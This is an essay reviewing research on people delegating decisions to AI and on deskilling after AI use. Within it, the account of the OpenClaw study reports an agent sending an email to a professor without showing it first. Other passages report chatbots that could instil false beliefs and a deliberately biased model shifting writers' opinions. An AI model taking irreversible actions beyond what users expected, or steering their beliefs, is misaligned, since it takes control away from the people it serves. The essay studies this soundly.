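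In a study by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, participants delegated in only about 29% of rounds, and nearly all their mistakes were failures to delegate. They kept the choice 47–48% of the time when they should have delegated it, but delegated only about 5% of the time when they should have kept it. These mistakes cost them roughly 70p on average, with £10 at stake. The researchers also asked participants how accurate they thought they were, and report that overconfidence doesn't explain the result.

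The experiment had no human advisor, so its results could reflect either an attachment to deciding or a dislike of algorithms. Guessing between two shapes also takes no effort and causes no dread, and some participants may have preferred it to watching a message that the advisor was choosing. Choosing between a urostomy bag and a replacement bladder is much harder and more frightening, which may be why so many patients in the surveys would rather leave decisions to a doctor.

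The London participants delegated as rarely when they could lose money as when they could win it, even though handing over a decision that turns out badly could leave them with less to regret. But keeping the choice may do people less good when they face losses, and many medical decisions are choices between losses. In two experiments with simulated purchases and card choices, DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2020), in *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice*, found that having a choice made people more satisfied with their gains but not with their losses.

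### What people say they would give an AI agent

The games involve one decision at a time. With an AI agent, a user can give up some parts of a task and keep others. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, distinguish four aspects of delegation:

- **Execution:** how much of the task the AI performs.
- **Collaboration:** how far the person stays involved.
- **Leadership:** how far the AI directs the work.
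- **Authority:** whether important actions still need the person's approval, or remain open to her review or veto.

A woman whose train home is cancelled could let an AI agent do all the searching and decide which routes are worth considering, but require her approval before it buys anything. She would have given up execution and leadership but kept authority.

Between April and July 2026, 289 American adults who had used AI before answered questions about 45 imagined tasks in nine areas of life. Each person considered one randomly chosen task from each area, which produced 2,601 answers to each main question. The central question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. People wanted it to do the entire task in 15% of answers, none of it in 16%, and part of it in the rest.

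| Area of life | Average (0 = none, 4 = all of it) | Chose "none" | Chose "the entire amount" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

Communication averaged 2.37, almost the same as travel, and had the largest share of people who would hand over everything (25.3%). Physical health averaged lower, at 1.95. Opinion on personal finance was divided in a way an average doesn't show, with both the second-highest share of people who wanted no AI and the third-highest share who wanted AI to do everything.

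People who trusted the AI more were willing to delegate more to it. After adjustment for the other factors measured, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with an increase of almost half a point in willingness to delegate, also on a five-point scale. People were also willing to delegate more if they had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and somewhat less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling. Privacy concerns made no separate difference.

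How much people wanted to collaborate with the AI was unrelated to how much of the task they wanted it to do. This supports Wheeler and colleagues' claim that involvement and automation are not opposites. For example, someone might want an agent to write a whole complaint to her landlord and still want to discuss every paragraph with it.

Raz's independence condition suggests that people have most reason to keep the decisions that shape their lives. Surprisingly, survey participants who said a task mattered more to their long-term well-being or identity did not want noticeably less automation, once the analysis had accounted for trust and the other factors. But if people distrust AI *because* a task is personal, comparing only people with equal trust may hide part of the effect of the task being personal. Trust in AI was in fact lowest for mental health. The survey therefore doesn't refute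 the idea that people keep the decisions that define them, but it supports it less directly than one might expect.

The evidence on final authority is also thinner than the paper's summary suggests. It comes from written answers about how people would like the AI to do the task, not from a rating scale, and only people who wanted at least some AI help had to answer. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66.2% asked for assistance or collaboration and 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task. A quarter asked for both. One participant wanted an agent to find a time for an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming". Only 8.8% explicitly reserved review, approval or the final say for themselves.

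That small share is weak evidence of a general preference for keeping authority. Participants may have taken their authority for granted, just as someone who asks a friend to look at flats doesn't add that the friend must not sign a lease, or they may not have thought about it. These possibilities have different consequences, but an agent that holds back only when explicitly told to would treat both groups as if they had given permission.

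Most participants used language models at least daily, and 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI. They were also judging systems they had to imagine, and people can easily agree to let an agent handle their correspondence when it has not yet sent anything.

### An email sent without a preview

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had twenty computer science students at Virginia Tech complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on the user's own machine and can read files, run commands and send messages. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent of this kind. The study used fictional files and a test email account.

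The students had the agent, OpenClaw, find a payment deadline in a folder, compare three internship offers, plan a two-day schedule, and check which version of an assignment was ready to submit. They also had it draft and send an email to a professor, which it did without showing them the email first.

Students' average trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, was 3.10 for the email task and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other four. The difference was much larger when they rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, with an average of 4.65 for the email and no more than 2.85 for any other task. When asked what had been most confusing or risky about the email task, all 20 students mentioned the lack of a confirmation step.

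Pochampally and colleagues use the term *delegation regret* for what a person feels when she accepts that an agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted beyond what she would have authorised. It differs from disappointment with a bad result and from confusion about what the system did. Eight students had a milder version of this in the scheduling task, when they discovered that the agent had saved a file they hadn't expected.

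However, students rated the email the least successful of the five tasks, with an average of 3.70, so some of their discomfort may have come from the quality of the message. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, so the email came right after a harmless file search and was the first action that reached another person. A replication that varied the order would help show whether this affected their discomfort.

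The researchers suggest that people demand to approve an action when it can't be undone and others can see it, rather than because of high stakes alone. The assignment check had the highest stakes, since a student could hand in the wrong version, but it didn't provoke the same demand. However, the agent only identified the right file, and the student could look at it before submitting anything. The comparison shows convincingly that people treat advice differently from action, but it can't separate the effect of irreversibility from that of visibility, as the researchers acknowledge.

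One student told the AI agent OpenClaw to send an email once it was written, but still thought that something should have stopped it from sending the email before a person had reviewed it. On an ordinary reading, the instruction gave the agent permission to send it. The student had apparently authorised this while expecting another chance to decide before the email went out.

Surgeons don't treat a patient's agreement in principle as permission to skip the second consent conversation. Similarly, the student wanted the agent to treat "send it" as agreement in principle and confirm before sending. Confirmation would slow the agent down slightly, but that seems worthwhile for an email to a professor. The students wanted a confirmation step much less for the file search, where the average was 2.85.

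### What people hand over in conversation

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud, 2026), the largest study of actual use, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with the AI assistant Claude over eight days in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, while Douglas and Duvenaud were at the University of Toronto.

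They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. But a transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the study mainly measures *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation will have one of these effects. It takes three forms:

- **Reality distortion potential:** the AI could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming that her colleagues are spying on her.
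- **Value judgement distortion potential:** the user leaves moral judgements to the AI, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion potential:** the user leaves decisions or actions that involve her values to the AI, such as what to write when she ends a relationship.

Disempowerment potential can exist without harm. The researchers compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about his illness. This creates disempowerment potential, but whether the patient is disempowered depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers his interests. By this measure, the man with bladder cancer who asks his doctor to choose the operation would show some action distortion potential, however carefully he had thought about it. The measure detects a certain kind of delegation but doesn't assess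 whether the person delegated well.

The classifiers rated each conversation as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. For action distortion, a user in a mild case might ask whether to send a message now but still make the decision. In a moderate case, the user regularly delegates some significant decisions, and in a severe case, the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

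Severe potential was rare. Reality distortion, the most common form, reached that level in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Value judgement distortion and action distortion were rarer, though each reached it in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate and severe cases together were more common, and action distortion, which includes delegated action, seems to have been the largest category among them. The researchers' closer analysis used 13,172 such conversations for action distortion, 7,883 for value judgement distortion and 7,200 for reality distortion.

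The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those about health care. Software development accounted for about 40% of all use but had a rate below 1%. Respondents in the American survey were most reluctant to delegate mental health and emotional support. People who bring personal problems to an AI are a different group, and some of them delegate a great deal: they ask for the exact words of a romantic message, send it almost unchanged, and come back for the next one.

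The ratings are approximate. Claude itself rated the conversations, and its ratings came within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases. That is a generous measure of agreement on a four-level scale, since it counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise. Even so, if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one in 1,300 would mean about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

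Sharma and colleagues found some signs of actual disempowerment. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief or acted on it, and in 0.018% they showed signs of having taken an action that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a message the AI drafted and immediately regretted it because it didn't sound like them. Such cases show up only if users return to the same conversation to report them, so the true figures are probably higher.

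This regret is nearly the opposite of the Virginia Tech students' objection that the agent had acted without a last check. The people who regretted their messages had been able to read every word before pressing send themselves. A confirmation step keeps people in control of an action, but it doesn't ensure that they think before confirming.

### Rising rates and high ratings

To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues needed older data than Anthropic normally keeps, so they used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

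The rise doesn't show that people in general were handing over more decisions, because only some users rate conversations, and the kind of user who does may have changed. For example, as models make fewer simple errors, users have fewer errors to complain about, and personal conversations could become a larger share of the feedback. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the rise, because the rates also rose within those topics. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was too gradual for the releases alone to explain it, and the researchers leave the cause open.

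In the same data, users gave a higher share of thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to the average conversation, for all three forms. This could support the view that users delegate willingly, since they seem to like the conversations in which they hand over the most.

Mill would have given such approval some weight, since a chatbot user, unlike a slave, can leave whenever she wants. But the ratings for actual disempowerment weaken this argument. Users who showed signs of having acted against their values gave fewer thumbs up than average, while those who had apparently come to believe something false gave more. People can withdraw their approval when they notice a problem, but a person with a false belief usually hasn't noticed it.

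Ratings also influence how companies build these systems, because developers often train models to produce answers that people prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one such training signal on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Selecting the answers it favoured did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. That is better than rewarding such replies, but it means that users may be choosing whether to defer to a system whose training does little to encourage or discourage deference.

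### Four ways a decision passes to AI

Handing a decision to AI "willingly" could mean very different things. A user may explicitly authorise an AI system to decide, gradually come to rely on it, or never change a setting that lets it act. She may also adopt it because her employer requires it or her competitors already have it. The three conditions of informed consent (capacity, understanding and voluntariness) are useful for comparing these cases.

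An *explicit grant* can meet that standard, and the London experiment comes closest to showing one. Participants knew the advisor's record and price, saw the shapes in question, and could refuse without penalty. Even under these nearly ideal conditions, they delegated less than was in their financial interest. The American survey recorded only hypothetical grants. The students gave OpenClaw real instructions, but the researchers had chosen the tasks, and the students evidently didn't understand that the agent would send the email without showing it to them first. By medical standards, their consent to the sending was therefore much weaker than their consent to the drafting.

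The usefulness of an explicit grant of permission also depends on its wording. In medicine, a surgeon who finds an unexpected problem can use professional norms to judge roughly how far the patient's consent extends. A general-purpose agent can take a much wider range of actions, and its user may not be able to list them. Pochampally and colleagues propose that users set permission by type of action, so that an agent might search files freely but always ask before sending anything. They admit that people may ignore such settings if there are too many.

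With *gradual reliance*, a person may hand over decisions without ever consenting to do so. A man asks an AI system how to phrase one difficult message, then asks about the next, and a year later he asks it whether to take a job. Every request was voluntary, but he never considered whether to let a machine run his personal life, because nobody asked him. Medical consent is different, because a patient who agrees to ten blood tests has not agreed to an operation.

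The Claude study found signs that reliance had already become extensive. Some users asked whether they should shower or eat first. Others addressed the AI as "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. The researchers looked at conversations one at a time, however, so they could not observe anyone becoming dependent. Within a conversation, moderate and severe action distortion potential more often stayed level than increased. Showing that reliance grows would require following the same people for months. (Whether it also weakens their skills is a separate question.)

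Some of these users might still be autonomous on Dworkin's account. A person who had reflected on her life and wanted an AI to direct it would resemble the monk with his abbot, and the researchers say that deference isn't inherently a problem. But many seem unable to reflect in this way. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, a category that includes people in acute crisis with seriously impaired judgement. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more likely the conversation was to have moderate or severe disempowerment potential.

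This finding complicates the AI4People contrast, which associated medicine with incapacity and AI with willing delegation. Some people who hand decisions to AI may lack the capacity to decide when they do so. A language model's rating of a transcript can't replace a capacity assessment, and people in great distress can often decide for themselves. But hospitals have staff whose job includes noticing when a patient can't, while a person using a chatbot may have nobody to notice this.

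An *unchanged default* is weaker evidence of willingness than an instruction or a habit. If an agent sends emails without asking, a user who leaves the setting alone may approve of it, not know about it, or have no way to change it. OpenClaw put the students in this position. They had never chosen to do without a preview, and 15 of the 20 asked for better previews once they saw the result. The researchers accept that their main finding is partly a reaction to this one design choice.

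None of these studies measured how many people leave such settings alone, or why. A default could satisfy the standard for consent if the system told the user plainly what it would do and let her easily change the setting before anything irreversible happened. Otherwise, leaving the default unchanged is very weak evidence that she consented. The same problem arose with the appointed fiduciary. If a doctor may proceed unless the patient objects, the patient has to know that there is something to object to.

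There is least evidence on whether people delegate to AI under pressure. Sharma and colleagues argue that people who work with AI may outcompete those who work without it, even if their output reflects their values less well. The others would then have to adopt AI or fall behind. This is plausible, but they don't test it. In the American survey, people reported what they wanted, not what their employers required. Workplace tasks scored 1.96, below the middle of the scale. Wheeler and colleagues also cite an audit of 844 occupational tasks. For nearly half of them, workers wanted more human control than experts considered necessary. If employers follow the experts, many people will delegate more at work than they would choose to.

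Whether such delegation is voluntary depends on who applies the pressure and what the worker stands to lose. An employer who threatens to dismiss a translator unless she accepts an AI system's drafts is coercing her if she has, or ought to have, a claim to the job. The stricter medical standard would probably rule out even a much milder threat. But employers may also legitimately choose the tools their staff use. If so, the choice of tool was never the translator's to delegate, just as a patient has no say in how the laboratory reads his slides. She may still be able to refuse responsibility for drafts she has no time to check.

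Competition is harder to classify because nobody makes a threat. A freelance translator whose rivals work twice as fast with AI will lose her clients if she refuses to use it, though no one has wronged her. Most accounts of coercion would call her choice voluntary. She resembles the Swiss outpatients who thought AI in health care was coming whatever they did, and she might well say she had no choice.

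## Can people take decisions back after delegating them for a long time?

Floridi and colleagues give the example of a pilot who turns off the autopilot. To take over safely, the pilot needs the right to do so, a working switch, enough information to notice when to use it, and the skill to fly the plane. The right alone might satisfy their requirement that delegation stay overridable "in principle", but long delegation can weaken the other three even if the pilot keeps that right.

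### A right without the means to use it

After an AI agent does something irreversible, a person can only stop it from doing the same thing again. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) counts sending an email, making a trade and deleting a database as irreversible tasks, and argues that they need stricter controls than reversible ones such as drafting the email. The students whose AI agent emailed a professor without showing them a preview had the right to stop the message but no chance to do so.

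Long delegation can also leave people with no alternative to the AI. Suppose a hospital lets AI read its slides for ten years and stops replacing the pathologists who retire. The hospital's contract may allow it to cancel at a month's notice, but it would have no pathologists left to take over the work.

Sometimes people have the means to take a decision back, but using them is dangerous for the person who does so. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes NarxCare, a system that screens patients' medication purchases to predict whether someone who asks for opioids might be addicted. It can count painkillers that a patient bought for a pet, so a doctor may have an excellent reason to disagree with it. Doctors remain responsible for how they treat their patients, but those who prescribe more than the system advises are labelled overprescribers and may lose their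 licence or even be prosecuted.

A supervisor can be responsible for decisions she doesn't control, even if nobody threatens her. Suppose a hospital asks a doctor to approve 300 AI-written letters in four hours. She may reject any of them and will take the blame for a bad one, but she has only 48 seconds to read each letter and check it against the patient's notes. Floridi and colleagues want accountability to be clearly allocated to people or organisations. Naming this doctor would formally do that, but it would protect the hospital more than its patients.

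### Noticing when to step in

People use most tools without thinking about them until something goes wrong. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who sees that a patient isn't holding his breath and pauses the MRI scan, because she knows that movement will spoil the image. AI systems rarely give such clear signs of failure. An image recognition system may mistake other bright yellow objects for bananas, and small changes to an image can make it give a wildly wrong answer with high confidence. Without warning signs, users have to rely on general claims about the system's accuracy, and they can't tell from those whether it is right this time.

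Some users trust the system too little, while others show *automation bias*, accepting a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which drivers of self-driving cars took longer to react the more they trusted the car. In another study they cite, the quality of consultants' problem-solving was 23% lower when a language model wrote the first draft of their report than when they wrote it themselves. The consultants could have changed anything in the draft, and presumably had the skill to do so.

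The Boeing 737 Max crashes are a counterpart to Floridi and colleagues' example. According to Buijsman and colleagues, the pilots did not know what was failing in the plane or how to correct it. They had the authority to fly it and years of training, but that training had not covered this failure.

A system that asks permission can spare people from having to notice anything for themselves, but only while they read the requests. If an agent asks 50 times a day and the right answer is nearly always yes, its user will learn to click yes without reading, and may approve a request to delete the wrong folder. This is called *approval fatigue*. It differs from automation bias, in which a person considers the recommendation but trusts it too much, because a person with approval fatigue no longer considers it at all.

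Buijsman and colleagues observe that people struggle to stay attentive when failures are rare, so they may supervise a more reliable agent less carefully. Tomašev and colleagues compare the problem to a manager having too many staff, and consider it crucial to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. The Virginia Tech students wanted their agent to ask before it sent an email, but they had used it for only five tasks. Checking whether they still read the requests after a year would be a better test of this safeguard.

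### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

A pilot who notices a problem and takes back control still needs the skill to fly the plane. The most direct evidence on whether professionals lose skills after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Doctors judge one another's performance partly by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma.

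*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres during roughly the three months before the centres introduced AI software and the three months after. As part of a trial, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so doctors still did some examinations unaided. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In these unaided examinations, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

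This was an observational comparison, so something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. In January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme. This allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies nearly doubled. The later patients included more men, which should have raised the detection rate, but they were slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the estimated effect. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not adjust for it.

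In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) writes that other differences between the patients probably remained. She also points out that the doctors' detection rate was 25.7% over both periods, below the American target of 35%, so the result may not apply to doctors with higher rates.

The examinations with AI are another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these 734 patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided a few months earlier, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The doctors may have lost more skill than the software could make up for, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The second possibility would also explain part of the drop in the unaided examinations.

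Even if the drop was real, the doctors may have redirected their attention rather than forgotten how to find adenomas. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter that shares the study's title. A doctor who expects software to spot growths might concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues call this *skill reallocation* and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when AI is absent or wrong. They recommend recording performance with and without AI separately and scheduling practice with the software off. In a reply published alongside the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Yuichi Mori say they designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

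In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a later trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and finally after its removal. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. This measure doesn't require laboratory results, but it is less well validated than the adenoma detection rate.

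| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced (Budzyń and colleagues) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that such an effect might fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, delegation would be easier to reverse than the Polish result implies.

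But the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out some loss of skill. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. These seven had also had about 17 more months of practice by then, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. That range excludes the Polish study's best estimate, a 31% fall, though the two studies measured different things.

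Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall after AI was introduced. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result a reassuring signal, but Pedersen and colleagues warn that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Doctors may therefore perform worse without AI during a period of routine use, but there is little evidence that the effect lasts.

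### Judgement after AI use in other fields

Pilots may be a less reassuring example than Floridi and colleagues intended. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite aviation research in which excessive automation reduced pilots' manual flying skills. Buijsman and colleagues report similar findings from office work. Auditors who had mostly worked with support software were worse at audit tasks than others with similar experience, and financial professionals said that as they came to rely on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do tasks unaided. However, the auditors may have differed in other ways, and the financial professionals were assessing their own knowledge.

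Experiments can rule out such differences, but the ones Buijsman and colleagues describe are short. Vicente and Matute (2023) had people classify medical images with help from a biased AI system. They made more errors than a group without help, and kept making more after the system was removed. In another study, AI prompts helped students write better comments on one another's work. When the prompts stopped, the comments became shorter and more generic. Buijsman and colleagues accept that this may not be deskilling, because the students may never have learned to write good comments by themselves.

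Zhou mentions a 2025 experiment in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed less brain activity related to the task than people who wrote without AI. The finding is about how hard they worked while they had help, so it doesn't establish that they would reason worse a month later.

None of these findings shows that patients or consumers lose decision-making capacity in the clinical sense. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma can still understand and weigh her own options, and nobody would appoint a surrogate for her. A man who has let an AI system manage his savings for ten years may no longer know what a bond fund is, but he has capacity if he can follow an explanation and weigh the options. He may need a longer explanation than he once did, and he may choose less well. These are real losses, but they are much smaller than that of the delirious man with pneumonia.

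### Autonomy within a domain

Buijsman and colleagues offer a better way to describe what such people may lose. They define *domain-specific autonomy* as the capacity for self-governed action within a particular area of skill or expertise. A doctor could lose some of it in diagnosis while still running the rest of her life as she likes. It has two components:

- **Skilled competence:** the ability to make informed judgements within the domain.
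- **Authentic value-formation:** the ability to form values and preferences about the domain that are genuinely one's own.

Competence can suffer immediately, when a person can't tell whether the system is failing, or gradually, as she gets less practice. Competence also includes *metacognition*, which here means monitoring one's own thinking and knowing when to doubt it. A doctor who can still make a diagnosis unaided may defer to a mistaken system because she has lost confidence in herself and no longer recognises when to use her skill.

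Buijsman and colleagues think some losses of competence don't matter. Calculators have made people worse at mental arithmetic, with little harm, and a programmer who can no longer write certain code alone may produce better programs with AI. They worry more about people losing control over their decisions and values. In an experiment they cite, people used a language model to help them write about whether social media is good for society. The researchers had biased the model towards one side. The writers tended to take that side, and still leaned towards it when asked for their opinion afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30% when it didn't.

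Buijsman and colleagues think a change of values is authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it, because otherwise she can't judge whether it suits her. This seems a reasonable minimum, but the experiment doesn't show that people fail it. Most of the writers didn't notice the bias, but they might have recognised it if someone had told them. People also pick up opinions from friends and colleagues without noticing, and few would call all of those opinions inauthentic. The stronger concern is that one company's model can push millions of people in the same direction when they are uncertain and have no reason to suspect it.

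Buijsman and colleagues first propose better warnings to protect competence. A system could alert its user when a case is unlike those in its training data, or NarxCare could show that a vet had prescribed the painkillers. They prefer this to current techniques for explaining AI outputs, which have done little to help people spot wrong answers. But warnings have the same problem as approval requests, because a doctor who sees one for every third patient will probably start to ignore them.

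Buijsman and colleagues also recommend giving people work of their own instead of having them correct a machine. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined the same scans independently, and women went for further tests if either found something suspicious. This made screening more sensitive and more efficient, and the radiologist continued to practise reading scans. Where people and AI must share a task, Buijsman and colleagues suggest that people regularly do it alone, as pilots must keep up their training. They acknowledge that researchers have yet to test whether such training makes up for the lack of warning signs.

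For values, Buijsman and colleagues propose *positive friction*, meaning small obstacles that make a user pause and think, together with systems that adapt to each user's values. The two proposals may conflict. If an earlier system has shifted a person's opinions, a system that adapts to her present values will treat those opinions as her own and reinforce them. Friction might help her notice the shift, but Buijsman and colleagues say this too needs more testing.

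### From willing delegation to unwilling loss

If long delegation erodes people's abilities or values, someone who gives up a decision willingly, like the AI users in AI4People, could end up losing it against her will, like the patients. The argument has four premises:

1. A person willingly delegates a certain kind of decision to AI.
2. Delegating it for a long time weakens her skill at making it, or changes the values she would use.
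3. She neither foresaw this change nor agreed to it.
4. The change is serious enough that she can no longer take the decision back and make it well.

If all four are true of someone, she has willingly delegated a decision and, without wanting to, lost the power to make it. One clear case would show that this can happen, but showing that it is common would take much more evidence than researchers have.

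There is good evidence that people sometimes delegate willingly, as in the London experiment with the artificial advisor. But researchers have not measured the skills of the people who delegated willingly in these studies. The Polish doctors, whose skills were measured, did not choose when to use AI, because the date determined whether the software was on. The doctors' patients had even less say, since the trial did not require their consent, and they bore the risk of a missed adenoma.

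The evidence that long delegation weakens skill is mixed, and the Polish and Norwegian results conflict. As for values, people in some experiments absorbed a system's bias, but those experiments lasted only a task or two. Years of use would plausibly have a larger effect, but people might also learn to recognise a system's habits and discount them, as they do with an opinionated colleague.

Whether the change is unwilling depends on what the person knew. Most of the writers in the social media experiment did not notice the bias, which supports the premise that people don't foresee or agree to such changes. The financial professionals, however, could describe their own decline. Someone who knows she is forgetting how to find her way around the city and still follows her phone has accepted the loss, roughly as a surgical patient who doesn't want an infection knowingly accepts the risk of one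 by agreeing to the operation. Telling people that they may lose a skill would therefore make some of these losses more voluntary, but it would not make them smaller.

The premise that people end up unable to take the decision back has the least support. The Polish doctors still found adenomas in more than a fifth of their patients, and the Norwegian doctors performed about as well after using AI as before. People can also relearn many skills if they have time. The premise is most plausible for work that takes years to master and that people may have to resume within seconds, such as flying a plane whose automation has just failed.

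The argument that people lose skills by delegating is much less plausible for the man with bladder cancer. He has never chosen between a bag and a replacement bladder before and will never have to again, so he has no practised skill to lose by leaving the choice to a doctor or a machine. He could still lose something more general if he stopped thinking about what he wants from his life, but delegating one decision is unlikely to cause that. The argument applies better to people who delegate the same kind of decision every day, such as the doctor who reads scans or the chatbot user who no longer writes her own messages.

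## Can a person authorise a machine to decide after losing capacity?

The delirious man with pneumonia involuntarily lost the ability to decide, but years earlier he could have chosen who would decide for him if that happened. Planning for incapacity involves both sides of the AI4People contrast, because a person willingly prepares for a loss she doesn't want. People already do this by writing instructions or appointing a relative. Bioethicists now debate whether software could take on part or all of the relative's job.

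### How medicine decides for patients who can't

When a patient lacks capacity, the people around her are supposed to follow a widely accepted order of priority, which Funer and Hempeler set out:

- **Expressed wishes:** they first look for what she decided while she had capacity, ideally in an *advance directive*, a document that gives instructions about future treatment or about who should decide.
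- **Substituted judgement:** if she left no instructions that apply, a surrogate, usually a relative, should choose what she would have chosen, judging by her values, her past choices and things she said.
- **Best interests:** if nobody knows enough about her values, or she never had capacity, the surrogate should choose what would benefit her most.

An advance directive takes priority partly because it is better evidence of what the patient wanted. Funer and Hempeler also cite Buchanan and Brock's argument that a person who signs a directive makes a decision, much as she does when she signs a consent form, and that a decision has a moral weight that a mere preference lacks.

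Most people never write a directive, and many directives don't cover the situation that arises. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes the case of S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stopped. Lack of oxygen severely damaged her brain, and six months later she is in a vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no directive. Her husband and her parents strongly disagree about whether she would have wanted to go on living like this.

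S's family has to use substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) divides this into the factual question of what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if she had capacity, and the moral claim that the surrogate should make that decision. Software that predicts preferences can help only with the factual question.

### How often surrogates are right

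An unconscious patient can't confirm a surrogate's guess, so researchers describe imaginary illnesses to people who have capacity, ask which treatments they would want, and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports the results of a systematic review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and discussing treatment preferences beforehand didn't improve accuracy. Several studies found that doctors were even less accurate than surrogates.

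Earp and colleagues write that surrogates' accuracy "seems to hover around chance". This is too harsh as a summary of the review, since tossing a coin between accepting and refusing a treatment would be right only half the time. They base the claim on cases where it is unclear which treatment is medically best, which is when families most need an answer.

The 68% may also overstate how well surrogates do in hospitals, where they are frightened or grieving. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes a study in which surrogates' own values and assumptions about life with dementia seemed to contribute to their recommendations. Patients' preferences about end-of-life care can also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences were stable but about 30% changed unpredictably.

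### From population averages to one person's emails

Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates' predictions of what patients would want with those of a simple rule that ignored who the patient was. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. They derived the rule from surveys of Americans, including one in which 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. In the scenarios suited to the comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than average, but in them, knowing the patient gave surrogates no advantage over a rule based on what most Americans want.

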